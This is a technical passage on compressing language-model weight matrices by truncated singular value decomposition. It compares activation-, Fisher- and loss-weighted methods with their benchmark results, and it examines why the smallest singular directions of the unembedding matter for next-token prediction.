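The training recipe probably matters too. Yunis found that stronger weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights during training, concentrates the spectrum in fewer directions. Two models with the same architecture and similar accuracy can therefore differ in how much of the spectrum can be safely removed, so a safe rank for one is only a starting guess for the other.

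## Ranking directions by their effect on activations and on the loss

A direction's gain alone doesn't determine how much of a layer's output it carries. Since 2022, researchers have therefore proposed compression methods that rank directions by their share of the layer's output or by their estimated effect on the model's loss.

### The output lost with one direction

Using the sum of rank-one pieces, a layer's output is Wx = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ. Dropping direction i removes the term σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ. Since uᵢ has length one, the squared length of that term is σᵢ²(vᵢ·x)². Averaged over inputs, the lost output is

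σᵢ² E[(vᵢ·x)²] = σᵢ² vᵢᵀCvᵢ, where C = E[xxᵀ].

The factor E[(vᵢ·x)²] is the second moment of the activations along vᵢ, which equals their variance plus the square of their mean. The mean matters because truncation removes its contribution too, unless the layer's bias is adjusted to restore it. Because the uᵢ are perpendicular, the squared output errors from dropping several directions add up.

Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, and the second moments of the activations along the two corresponding input directions are 0.01 and 4. The directions contribute 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 and 1 × 4 = 4 to the output energy (the mean squared length of the output). Dropping the smaller singular value removes about 98 per cent of this energy, and dropping the larger one removes about 2 per cent. Yet dropping the smaller one removes only 10 per cent of the sum of the squared matrix entries, the measure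 used in the Eckart–Young theorem.

### Fisher-weighted SVD

Hsu and colleagues weight each entry of the matrix by its effect on the task. They estimate an entry's Fisher information, which is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that entry, averaged over the training data. They then look for the low-rank matrix W′ that minimises

Σ Îᵢⱼ(Wᵢⱼ − W′ᵢⱼ)².

This problem has no closed-form solution when every entry has its own weight. Hsu and colleagues therefore give all the entries that multiply the same input coordinate one shared weight, the sum of their Fisher information. They multiply each column of W by the square root of its weight, truncate the result, and divide the columns by the same square roots.

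For a single token, the gradient with respect to Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ is the gradient with respect to output i. A column's weight is then the average over tokens of xⱼ² times the squared length of δ. So the method roughly measures the second moment of each input coordinate, with extra weight on tokens where the loss is sensitive to the layer's output. It protects a small singular direction concentrated on a few heavily weighted coordinates, but protects one spread over many coordinates less well because it ignores correlations between them.

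The method needs labeled task data and a backward pass over the training set. In 2022 it clearly improved on plain truncation. When BERT was cut from 109.5 to 66.5 million parameters without further training, its average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was 59.4 with this method and 42.9 with plain truncation. The original model scored 84.1.

### Scaling the input channels

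*ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) drops the gradients and uses only the size of the activations. It runs a small sample of text through the model, records the mean absolute value of each input coordinate, and raises it to a power α that sets the strength of the correction. These numbers form a diagonal matrix S. The method truncates WS and multiplies the result by S⁻¹, so columns of W that multiply outlier coordinates count for more in the truncation.

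Because S is diagonal, the scaling also ignores correlations, and the singular values of WS don't measure the output error. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, give an example in which dropping the smallest scaled singular value, 0.1, causes an error of 1.1, while dropping the next smallest, 0.9, causes an error of 0.7. This method may therefore keep or drop a small direction for reasons unrelated to its contribution to the output.

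### Whitening before truncation

SVD-LLM, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the full second-moment matrix. Let the columns of X be the activation vectors from the calibration text, and let C = XXᵀ. The Cholesky decomposition finds a lower triangular matrix S with SSᵀ = C. The squared output error of a compressed matrix W′ is then

‖(W − W′)X‖² = tr[(W − W′)C(W − W′)ᵀ] = ‖(W − W′)S‖².

The right-hand side is an ordinary matrix-approximation problem for WS, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies. The method truncates the singular value decomposition of WS and multiplies the result by S⁻¹. The squared output error equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values of WS, and no other matrix of the same rank has a smaller error on the calibration text. The step is called whitening because the coordinates of S⁻¹X are uncorrelated and equally large.

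In the example with gains of 3 and 1, the activations along the two singular directions might be correlated, with a mean product of 0.18. In coordinates along those directions, C then has rows (0.01, 0.18) and (0.18, 4), and S has rows (0.1, 0) and (1.8, 0.872). After multiplying by the gains, WS has rows (0.3, 0) and (1.8, 0.872) and singular values of about 2.02 and 0.13. Dropping the smaller singular value reduces the output energy by 0.017. Deleting one of W's own singular directions reduces it by at least 0.09, more than five times as much.

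Whitened truncation therefore seldom deletes a singular direction of W completely. If Uₖ holds the k leading left singular vectors of WS, then W′ = UₖUₖᵀW. The compressed layer's output is the original output projected onto the k directions in which outputs are largest on the calibration text. This projection keeps a fraction ‖Uₖᵀuᵢ‖² of direction i's squared output. In the example, it keeps 98 per cent for the direction with gain 1 and 2 per cent for the direction with gain 3.

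For any compression method, the ratio ‖(W − W′)vᵢ‖²/σᵢ² measures how much each singular direction of the original matrix W changed. A value near 0 means the direction survived, and a value near 1 usually means the compression removed it. Computing the ratio takes only the original and compressed weights, so anyone who has both can check which small directions the method removed.

The Cholesky step fails if the calibration activations have no component in some direction, because C is then not positive definite. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding λI to C, with λ small. This adds the term λ‖W − W′‖², which is λ times the error that plain truncation minimises, to the quantity being minimised. Directions that the calibration text hardly uses are then ranked by their gain again, and a larger λ protects high-gain directions that may matter on other text.

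### Selecting components by their predicted effect on the loss

A small output error can still do harm if later layers amplify it. Abbasi and colleagues estimate the effect on the loss itself. If G is the gradient of the calibration loss with respect to W, and H = GS⁻ᵀ, then removing component i of WS changes the loss by approximately

ΔLᵢ ≈ −σᵢuᵢᵀHvᵢ,

where σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ now belong to WS. The estimate can be positive or negative.

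At each step, Zero Sum SVD considers the smallest remaining component of every matrix for removal. If the predicted changes in loss so far add up to more than zero, it removes the candidate with the smallest predicted decrease. Otherwise, it removes the one with the smallest predicted increase. It continues until the model is small enough. Estimating these changes requires one set of gradients as well as the activations.

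Abbasi and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on LLaMA-7B, Meta's language model from 2023. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia articles, where the uncompressed model scores 5.68.

| Component removed next | 60% of parameters kept | 40% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted decrease in loss | 369,350 | 182,452 |
| Smallest singular value of WS in any matrix | 32,750 | 803,599 |
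| Smallest predicted change, in any order | 88.7 | 341.3 |
| Smallest predicted change, smallest component of each matrix first | 12.0 | 51.8 |
| Zero-sum rule | 11.4 | 45.2 |

Removing the components that were harmful according to the gradient destroyed the model. A first-order estimate is reliable only for small changes, and these edits remove thousands of components. Most of the benefit comes from choosing components whose removal is predicted to change the loss only slightly, and from following the order within each matrix. Balancing positive and negative predicted changes helps a little more.

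Zero Sum SVD removes components within a matrix in the same order as SVD-LLM, but it differs in how many it removes from each matrix. This difference accounts for its lower perplexity (11.4, compared with 13.1 for SVD-LLM, at 60 per cent kept).

### Weighting the outputs as well as the inputs

The truncation itself can also take the loss into account. In *Compressing What Matters*, Ntovas, Doumanoglou and colleagues (2026) minimise ‖Î(W − W′)X‖, where the diagonal matrix Î weights each output neuron by the root mean square of the gradient of the loss with respect to that neuron's output. This makes the truncation more likely to keep a small singular direction if it feeds neurons that affect the loss. The method needs 256 text samples to estimate the second moments of X and the task's whole training set to compute the neuron weights.

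They tested it on BERT models fine-tuned for eight GLUE tasks, at five compression levels and without further training. It beat whitening alone in 35 of the 40 cases. When they instead built the neuron weights from the Fisher information of individual parameters, as Hsu and colleagues do, the result was worse than whitening alone in 26 cases. This may be because a parameter's gradient includes the size of the input, which the whitening already accounts for.

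Plain truncation also does badly on a fine-tuned BERT model. With 10 per cent of the parameters removed, the F1 score on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, fell from 0.91 to 0.37 under plain truncation but was 0.92 with neuron weights. With half removed, accuracy on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 85 per cent to 37 per cent under plain truncation, where random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33 per cent. Accuracy fell to 67 per cent under whitening and 71 per cent with neuron weights.

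A diagonal matrix of neuron weights ignores correlations between outputs. Several methods from 2026 replace it with a full matrix G and minimise ‖G^½(W − W′)C^½‖, which again has a closed-form solution by truncation. They differ in how they measure sensitivity:

- KFAC-SVD, which Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, introduced, uses the gradient of the loss on the actual next token.
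- *IO-SVD* (2026) uses the change in the model's predicted probabilities.
- Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026), in *Complete-SVD*, count changes to all logits equally, including those of unlikely tokens.

### Perplexity and accuracy at stated compression ratios

Papers differ on whether a compression ratio of 0.8 means keeping or removing 80 per cent of the parameters. Kalle and colleagues tested the two kinds of weighting separately on Llama 2-7B, whose uncompressed perplexity on WikiText-2 is 5.47.

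| Weighting | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain truncation) | 19,438 | 31,062 | 44,495 |
| Sensitivity of the logits only | 21.8 | 81.9 | 290.0 |
| Activations only | 8.5 | 10.9 | 17.3 |
| Both | 7.5 | 9.3 | 13.3 |

Plain truncation that keeps 60 per cent does worse than guessing uniformly among Llama 2's roughly 32,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 32,000. Weighting by the activations accounts for most of the improvement over plain truncation.

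Plain truncation may be less destructive in larger models. In 2024, Wang and colleagues used it to remove 20 per cent of the parameters of four LLaMA models and got perplexities of 20,061 at 7 billion parameters, 946 at 13 billion, 54 at 30 billion and 11 at 65 billion. SVD-LLM still did much better on the largest model, with a perplexity of 6.6.

The next table gives results for two more recent models. Each cell shows perplexity on WikiText-2, perplexity on C4 (a large sample of web pages), and average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores about 33%. All methods used WikiText-2 for calibration. The Complete-SVD figures come from Kalle and colleagues and the rest from Thoma and colleagues.

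| Method | Llama 3-8B, 90% kept | Llama 3-8B, 70% kept | Qwen3-8B, 90% kept | Qwen3-8B, 70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 6.1 / 9.5 / 63.3 | same | 9.7 / 15.5 / 62.0 | same |
| Fisher-weighted SVD | 42.1 / 60.0 / 48.9 | 716 / 838 / 33.4 | 17.0 / 24.8 / 53.8 | 41.4 / 68.8 / 42.7 |
| ASVD | 65.1 / 77.6 / 47.9 | 10,989 / 9,400 / 33.0 | 20.4 / 30.0 / 51.2 | 70.7 / 97.0 / 43.1 |
| SVD-LLM | 10.1 / 39.6 / 52.3 | 34.6 / 376 / 37.7 | 12.5 / 27.4 / 56.0 | 17.1 / 63.1 / 45.8 |
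| KFAC-SVD | 8.5 / 23.0 / 55.8 | 16.2 / 107 / 43.7 | 11.3 / 23.4 / 56.7 | 14.0 / 45.1 / 48.2 |
| Complete-SVD | 8.7 / 22.4 / 55.8 | 16.8 / 95.3 / 44.2 | 11.7 / 23.4 / 56.7 | 15.0 / 47.5 / 47.8 |
| KFAC-SVD with unequal ranks | 6.5 / 10.9 / 61.8 | 10.7 / 33.7 / 49.9 | 9.8 / 16.0 / 62.6 | 11.7 / 28.1 / 53.3 |

Scores on older models do not reliably predict scores on newer ones. With 70 per cent of the parameters kept, SVD-LLM raised the perplexity of the 2023 LLaMA-7B from 5.7 to 9.6, but it raised that of Llama 3-8B from 6.1 to 34.6. At the same level of compression, every method with equal ratios lost most of Llama 3's accuracy above guessing.

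Kalle and colleagues report that, with equal ratios and WikiText-2 for calibration, Complete-SVD had the lowest C4 perplexity on every model they compared. However, KFAC-SVD scored worse in their runs than in those of Thoma and colleagues. Against Thoma and colleagues' published figures, Complete-SVD still has a clear lead on Llama 3 at 70 per cent kept, but it no longer leads on Qwen3. The difference between the two methods is small enough to depend on the settings.

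Neither perplexity nor multiple-choice accuracy reliably predicts other behaviour. Kalle and colleagues also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. On Qwen3-8B with 90 per cent kept, IO-SVD had the highest multiple-choice average of the methods they compared, at 57.9 per cent, but its IFEval score halved from 24.4 to 12.2 per cent. Complete-SVD had a lower multiple-choice average but scored 21.3 per cent on IFEval.

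### How much calibration data, and from where

The usual calibration sample is 256 sequences of 2048 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens. Using fewer sequences does little harm. Kalle and colleagues cut the sample to 32 sequences for Llama 2-7B at 80 per cent kept, and perplexity rose only from 7.53 to 7.61. Those 32 sequences contain 65,536 activation vectors, far more than the 4096 needed to span a typical layer's input space.

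The sample size matters more for methods that compute one gradient per sequence. GFWSVD, a later extension of Fisher-weighted SVD, fits its weights to such gradients, so 256 sequences provide at most 256 independent directions of change in a matrix with millions of entries. Thoma and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2570 for GFWSVD on Llama 3-8B at 90 per cent kept. Their own method, KFAC-SVD, collects statistics for every token in the same sample and reached a perplexity of 8.5.

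The source of the calibration text has a much larger effect. When Kalle and colleagues compressed Llama 3-8B to 70 per cent with Complete-SVD, calibrating on C4 instead of WikiText-2 raised the WikiText-2 perplexity from 16.8 to 51.2 and lowered the C4 perplexity from 95.3 to 36.2. A score on the calibration corpus can therefore greatly overstate how well a compressed model will perform in use.

Whitening can do worse than simpler methods on unfamiliar text. With 90 per cent of Mistral-7B kept, SVD-LLM had a lower perplexity than ASVD on WikiText-2 (6.5 against 9.1) but a higher one on C4 (15.1 against 13.4). A precise fit to the calibration activations lets the method delete directions that the calibration text rarely activates, even those with high gain. Small directions survive if the calibration sample activates them, so the sample should include every kind of input on which the model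 has to keep working, such as code, other languages, or requests that it should refuse.

### Dividing the rank among matrices

The simplest rule keeps the same share of parameters in every matrix. Even small savings then remove many singular directions, since a square matrix cut to 90 per cent of its parameters loses 55 per cent of its directions. Zero Sum SVD avoids part of this loss. If a matrix's rank after selection is too high to save storage, the method leaves the matrix whole and so keeps all its small directions.

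Earlier methods looked for better divisions in different ways:

- Yuan and colleagues tried nine ratios for each layer and measured the perplexity each time. On LLaMA-7B, the search took about 5.5 hours.
- *Dobi-SVD* (2025) learns the cut-off for each layer by gradient descent, which took 19 hours on the same model in a timing by Abbasi and colleagues.
- Wang, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *SVD-LLM V2*, set each matrix's ratio from its theoretical truncation error. In the comparison by Thoma and colleagues, this barely improved on equal ratios.

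LEMS, the method of Thoma and colleagues, predicts the damage from cutting each matrix to each possible rank. The prediction is the product of three factors. The first is the share of the squared weighted singular values that the cut would discard. The second, which sets the scale for each matrix, is the measured change in the model's predicted probabilities when that matrix alone is compressed to a tenth of its parameters. The third is a penalty that is larger for early blocks, whose errors pass through more layers. A standard optimiser then finds the ranks with the lowest total predicted damage.

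With 60 per cent of Llama 3-8B kept, equal ratios across matrices gave a perplexity of 34.0. Allocating rank across matrices by the first factor alone raised it to 65.7. Adding the measured scale lowered it to 27.6, and adding the depth penalty as well lowered it to 16.1. Singular values are thus a poor basis for comparing matrices, even after weighting. Abbasi and colleagues also found this when they pooled singular values across the model.

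With 90 per cent kept, this division of rank raised KFAC-SVD's average accuracy on Llama 3-8B from 55.8 to 61.8 per cent, close to the original model's 63.3. It also nearly removed the difference between KFAC-SVD and SVD-LLM on the Qwen3 models. For someone with limited time, improving the division of rank is probably a better first step than choosing between the more elaborate weightings.

The searches broadly agree on which matrix types need protection. Yuan and colleagues found feed-forward matrices more sensitive than attention matrices, and Zero Sum SVD keeps more rank in the feed-forward matrices, and less in the query and key matrices, than equal ratios would. This fits the decile experiment on Pythia, in which the smallest singular values mattered in the up and down matrices but not in the query and key matrices. There is no such simple pattern across layers. In BERT, Ntovas and colleagues'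 method gave more rank to the down matrices in early layers but to the value matrices in later ones.

### Retraining, or truncating less

Further training can recover much of the performance lost to compression, and it reduces the differences between methods. After Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their compressed BERT models, the GLUE average rose from 42.9 to 80.1 for plain truncation and from 59.4 to 82.2 for Fisher-weighted SVD. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights, on LLaMA-7B with 60 per cent of its parameters removed. Perplexity fell from 42.3 to 17.9 for SVD-LLM and from 57,057 to 44.8 for ASVD.

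Newer methods need less data for the repair. *Per-Matrix Optimality Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower perplexity with 256 calibration sequences than SVD-LLM reached with LoRA and 50,000 training examples. *AA-SVD* adjusts all the matrices in a block together. Abbasi and colleagues truncate, take one gradient step, and truncate again. With 40 per cent of LLaMA-7B kept, ten rounds lowered its perplexity from 45.2 to 18.5.

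None of this training raises the rank of the compressed matrices. It can change which directions they keep, but only based on the training text. If a small direction mattered only for inputs missing from that text, the training loss would provide no signal to restore it.

Storing the weights at lower precision can reduce the number of singular directions that must be removed to reach a given size. To shrink LLaMA-7B's matrices to 40 per cent of their size, Abbasi and colleagues kept 80 per cent of the parameters and stored them in 8 bits instead of 16. Perplexity was 6.7, compared with 45.2 for truncation alone. If every matrix were compressed by the same ratio, a square matrix would lose 60 per cent of its singular directions under the combined approach and 80 per cent under truncation alone.

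## The output matrix, where small directions separate likely tokens

Later layers can amplify or cancel the error from truncating a matrix inside a network, so it is hard to trace why deleting a particular direction did harm. This is easier to trace in the unembedding, which is followed only by the softmax, a fixed formula that turns the logits into predicted probabilities. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) found that the smallest directions affect predictions far more than their gains suggest, and traced the effect to differences between the few most likely tokens.

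### Two measures of a change in the logits

The softmax gives token t the probability exp(ℓₜ)/Σ exp(ℓₛ), where ℓₜ is its logit and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Xu therefore subtracts the average of each column of the unembedding from that column before decomposing the matrix. Xu also multiplies in the learned weights of the final normalisation, the step that rescales the hidden state before it reaches the unembedding.

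Suppose a change to the hidden state moves token t's centred logit by δₜ. The squared logit distance is D = Σ δₜ². The Fisher term is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability pₜ:

F = ½ Σ pₜ(δₜ − δ̄)², where δ̄ = Σ pₜδₜ.

For small changes, F is close to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

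Xu's example is a sentence about pouring milk into a container, where "cup" and "glass" each have probability one half. Raising the logit of "cup" by ε and lowering that of "glass" by ε gives D = ε² + ε² = 2ε². The weighted average change is zero, so F = ½(½ε² + ½ε²) = ε²/2. If the two tokens instead have probability one in a million each, the same change still gives D = 2ε², but F is about ε²/1,000,000, which is 500,000 times smaller.

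Both measures can also be written as sums over pairs of tokens:

D = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δₛ)² and 2F = Σ pₜpₛ(δₜ − δₛ)²,

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has about 8 billion pairs. D gives them all equal weight, whereas F depends almost entirely on the few pairs in which both tokens are likely.

Moving the state a distance c along singular direction vᵢ changes the logits by cσᵢuᵢ. Dividing F by D cancels the singular value and leaves ½Varₚ(uᵢ), half the probability-weighted variance of the entries of uᵢ. A small singular value means that tokens differ little along vᵢ across the vocabulary as a whole, but it doesn't determine how much the likely tokens differ.

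In a hypothetical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, half the tokens have coordinate 0.1 along one singular direction and half have −0.1, with "cup" and "glass" in the same half. The gain is √1000, about 32, but moving the state along this direction doesn't change the odds between "cup" and "glass". Along another direction, "cup" has coordinate 1, "glass" has −1 and every other token has 0. The gain is only √2, about 1.4, but moving the state by 0.5 changes those odds by a factor of about 2.7.

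### Replacing one band at a time

Xu tested ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 1.7B and 8B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model processed 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens and predicted the next token. Xu sorted the unembedding's singular directions by gain and divided them into twenty bands of equal size, about 205 directions each in Llama. Xu then replaced the hidden state's component in one band with its average over 512 of the documents and measured the effect on the other 1,024.

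As a control, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with as many directions as the band, then rescaled each random change to the length of the band's change in that document. The rescaling matters because the hidden states vary a lot along the bottom band. Shortly before the output, the band held on average 1.5 to 6.6 times the 5 per cent of the variance that would be its even share. Without rescaling, the band's changes had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of the random ones in eight of the models, so a larger effect on the prediction would have been unsurprising.

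Changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes of the same length in every model, but they changed the prediction and the loss several times as much. The KL divergence they caused was 3.5 times that of random changes in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3-1.7B.

Xu divides the ratio F/D by the same ratio for random changes and calls the result the consequence spectrum. For most bands it stays within about a factor of two of 1. It rises steeply over the last few bands and peaks at the bottom one in every model. High variance alone doesn't explain this peak. In one run, the bottom band's value was between 12 and 38, whereas a subspace of the same size along the directions in which the states vary most had values of only 0.4 to 2.5.

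Calling these directions a null space, as papers often do, is misleading for Xu's models. The mean squared gain in the bottom band was 31 to 41 per cent of the average over all directions. Only the Qwen models had singular values close to zero in that band, two in the 8B model and three in the 1.7B.

The largest singular values still matter. Loss is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a rise of 0.69 nats halves the probability of the correct token. In nine models, replacing the top band raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats, at least as much as replacing the bottom band did. In Llama, it raised the loss by 0.60 nats, compared with 0.79 for the bottom band. Replacing the top band raises the loss by moving the logits a long way, so gain is a fair guide to that band's importance.

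The harm from replacing the bottom band is also very uneven, so a test on a handful of prompts could easily miss it. In the median document, the loss rose by about as much as under a random change, or slightly less. The worst-affected tenth of documents accounted for 63 to 115 per cent of the total excess loss; a figure above 100 means the remaining documents did better than under random changes. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48 per cent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for random changes.

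Xu repeated the comparison on code, at earlier positions in the text, and in instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, 56 combinations in all. The equal-length result held in all of them except Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code. The tests went no further than 128 tokens, did not use chat formatting, and covered only models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The result also concerns only the output matrix and is separate from the evidence Staats and colleagues found inside transformer blocks.

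### Three tests of the explanation

If the bottom band matters because likely tokens differ along it, the difference between the unembedding rows of the two leading tokens should have a large subspace share there. This difference is the direction that changes the odds between the two tokens. A random direction would have 5 per cent of its squared length in the band. For two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the expected share is about 2 per cent, because the gains there are small. For the two leading tokens, Xu found a share several times 5 per cent.

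Word frequency explains part of this. Pairs of tokens drawn according to how often the model predicts them had 7 to 11 times the share of uniformly drawn pairs. The leading pair's share was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the frequency-weighted pairs. The band therefore mostly distinguishes common tokens from one another, and the particular context contributes less. When Xu sorted documents by this share, the excess loss was near or below zero in groups with an average share under 5 per cent and rose only above that level.

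The second test measured which probabilities changed. Of the extra KL divergence caused by the bottom band, 44 to 64 per cent came from probability moving between the two leading tokens and all the others, and another 27 to 51 per cent came from probability moving within the leading pair. So the band does more than separate the two leading tokens from each other, although nearly all of its extra effect involves them.

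Xu also copied bottom-band components into each recipient document from a donor document whose most likely token was the recipient's second most likely. In nine models, this moved the recipient's odds towards the donor's more than a random replacement did. The median extra movement was 15 to 54 per cent of the gap in log-odds. In Qwen3-8B it was 13 per cent, with a confidence interval that included zero. Randomly chosen donors did not produce this movement, perhaps because they give almost no probability to either of the recipient's top two tokens.

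The third test changed the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A high temperature spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary, so F weights pairs of tokens much as D does, and the bottom band's advantage should disappear. At temperature 0.5, the KL divergence was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of random changes. At temperature 8, it was 0.09 to 0.30 times that of random changes, almost the same as the ratio for D.

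These results support the explanation well, but they don't show how training produces the pattern. Xu draws a possible explanation from theoretical work on simplified models, in which training keeps increasing the logit gap between plausible and implausible tokens while the gaps among plausible tokens stay finite. Directions that separate plausible from implausible tokens would then have large singular values, and directions that separate plausible tokens from each other would have small ones. The data fit the prediction about small singular values, but Xu found no clear evidence that the top band mainly excludes implausible tokens.

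### Truncating the unembedding

Replacing a band's component with its average is equivalent to truncating the unembedding and adding a constant correction to the logits. Xu used this to compare plain truncation by singular value with two other ways of choosing which 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the rank to delete.

Truncation by expected Fisher term ranks the singular directions by the average F that deleting each would cause on the calibration documents:

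κᵢ = ½ E[σᵢ²(vᵢ·(x − x̄))² Varₚ(uᵢ)],

where x is the normalised hidden state and x̄ its average. Without the factor ½Varₚ(uᵢ), this would be the output energy lost with the direction, measured around the mean. Whitened truncation, adapted from SVD-LLM, minimises the average squared error in the logits on calibration text and can delete any subspace of the required size.

| Truncation | Change in loss with 20 per cent of the rank deleted |
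|---|---|
| Singular value | 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than random truncation |
| Expected Fisher term | 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random truncation |
| Whitened | less than the Fisher ranking in nine of ten models |

Truncation by singular value did more harm than deleting random directions in every model and at all three sizes. A gap of 1.24 nats multiplies perplexity by about 3.5. Truncation by expected Fisher term did less harm than random truncation in all ten models at 10 and 20 per cent. At 5 per cent, it did less harm in seven models, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. At 20 per cent, the directions selected by expected Fisher term overlapped with those selected by singular value by at most 27 per cent.

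Whitening did best overall, even though it treats errors in all logits equally. It accounts for the large variance along the bottom band, and at 20 per cent only 47 to 63 per cent of the subspace it deleted lay in the four bottom bands. Xu also combined whitening with the Fisher term, but this improved on whitening alone in only a minority of models. This agrees with the results for whole models, where weighting by activations brought most of the improvement over plain truncation.

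Small cuts are more useful in practice here than in a square matrix. Llama 3.1 8B's unembedding has 128,256 rows and 4096 columns, so storing it as two factors saves space once about 3 per cent of the directions are removed. Removing 5 per cent saves about 2 per cent of its storage, and removing 20 per cent saves about 17 per cent. Xu did not retrain the truncated models. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap between plain and weighted truncation in BERT, so it might also do so here.

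### Attention sinks

The bottom band is also used earlier in the network. Each attention head's weights over the available tokens must sum to one, even when none of those tokens is useful. Heads often put the excess weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) divides the unembedding matrix's singular directions into twenty bands to study the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the 13B model, the feed-forward block of layer 3 adds a very long vector to the first token's state. This vector lies almost entirely within the bottom band, the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values. Attention heads use it as a sink until the last few layers remove it. When Cancedda filtered the block's output, the loss stayed high unless the filter kept the bottom band.

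To check whether the band also carried important information about other tokens, Cancedda swapped filtered components between tokens at the same position in different texts. The first token's state can't depend on later tokens, so it is identical in every text and the swap leaves it unchanged. With the sink preserved, including the bottom band no longer produced a sudden drop in loss. Filtering only the first token brought the drop back. Cancedda concluded that the band's main function inside the network is to support attention sinks.

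A filter that spares the bottom band can remove much of the spectrum just above it. Deleting a quarter of the directions in this way after layer 12 of the 13B model raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74 nats, or from 11.8 to 15.5 in perplexity. When the filter deleted 10 per cent of the directions after layer 3 but spared the bottom band, the model still wrote coherent text about grizzly bears. It produced strings of repeated fragments when the filter instead removed the directions weakest in both the embedding and the unembedding. Cancedda used 405 English prompts in the main experiments and tested only pretrained models, before instruction and safety tuning.

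### Neurons that regulate confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes another use for the smallest singular directions. Some neurons in the final feed-forward block have large output weights but barely affect the logits directly, because they write almost entirely into these directions. They do make the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation divides the whole state by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together.

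If two logits are 4 and 2, the odds between the tokens are 7.4 to 1. Doubling the divisor turns the logits into 2 and 1, and the odds fall to 2.7 to 1. The same token is still more likely, but the model is less confident. This is why the neurons are called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is.

Stolfo and colleagues separated this indirect route from any direct effect by fixing each neuron's activation at its average and measuring the change in loss, first letting the normalisation adjust and then holding its divisor constant. The divisor accounted for about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, and about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. In GPT-2 Small, one entropy neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented large losses when the model gave a wrong token high probability. Limiting this neuron's activation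 on repeated passages reduced prediction entropy by up to 70 per cent.

They worked with a narrower set of directions than Xu's band. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values fall almost to zero for roughly the last dozen of 768 directions, and in LLaMA-2 they analysed the bottom 1 per cent.

Truncating the unembedding matrix disturbs neither of these mechanisms. Attention sinks operate in earlier layers, and the normalisation computes its divisor from the full hidden state before the unembedding. Truncation removes only the band's direct contribution to the logits, which Xu isolated by holding the divisor fixed. When Xu let the divisor change too, the bottom band still changed the prediction and the loss more than random changes of equal length. Deleting the same directions from the hidden state, or from the matrices that write into it, is riskier because it can disrupt all three functions at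 once.

### Experiments in which removal seemed harmless

In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) deleted the bottom 5 per cent of the unembedding's singular directions and reported that the tokens the model would have generated kept their top rankings. They call the space spanned by the deleted directions a "reasoning subspace" and use the hidden state's component in it to detect false answers. On a set of factual questions, their detector for Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.4, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while one using randomly chosen singular directions scored 59.5. The subspace evidently carries information about whether an answer is right, but this doesn't show that the information reflects reasoning.

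Xu repeated the deletion in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on web text. The original top token stayed first in 47 per cent of documents, compared with 68 per cent after random deletions of equal length. The prompts and scoring differ from HARP's, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. HARP also deletes the component outright instead of replacing it with its average. This changes the state drastically in Qwen3-8B, where the band holds 69 per cent of the state's squared length on average. Deleting the band there lowered the original top token's median rank to 37,732, and even random deletions of the same length lowered it to 1110. A truncated unembedding should therefore include the constant correction.

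Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tested whether the small directions help regulate confidence by deleting the smallest 5, 10 and 15 per cent of singular values from the unembedding of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was largely unchanged. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. The edit left the entropy neurons' main route through the normalisation intact, so the small effect on calibration is weak evidence about those neurons.

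Their accuracy result is compatible with Xu's. A multiple-choice answer depends on the logits of a few letter tokens, whereas the loss on ordinary text depends on whichever words are likely. Accuracy also stays the same if as many answers become right as become wrong. The letters may differ little along the bottom band. Anyone with the weights can check this by subtracting the letters' unembedding rows from one another and computing each difference's subspace share. If the shares are well below 5 per cent, a multiple-choice test is a poor way to detect damage from deleting the band.

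## Adversarial perturbations along directions in which the data hardly vary

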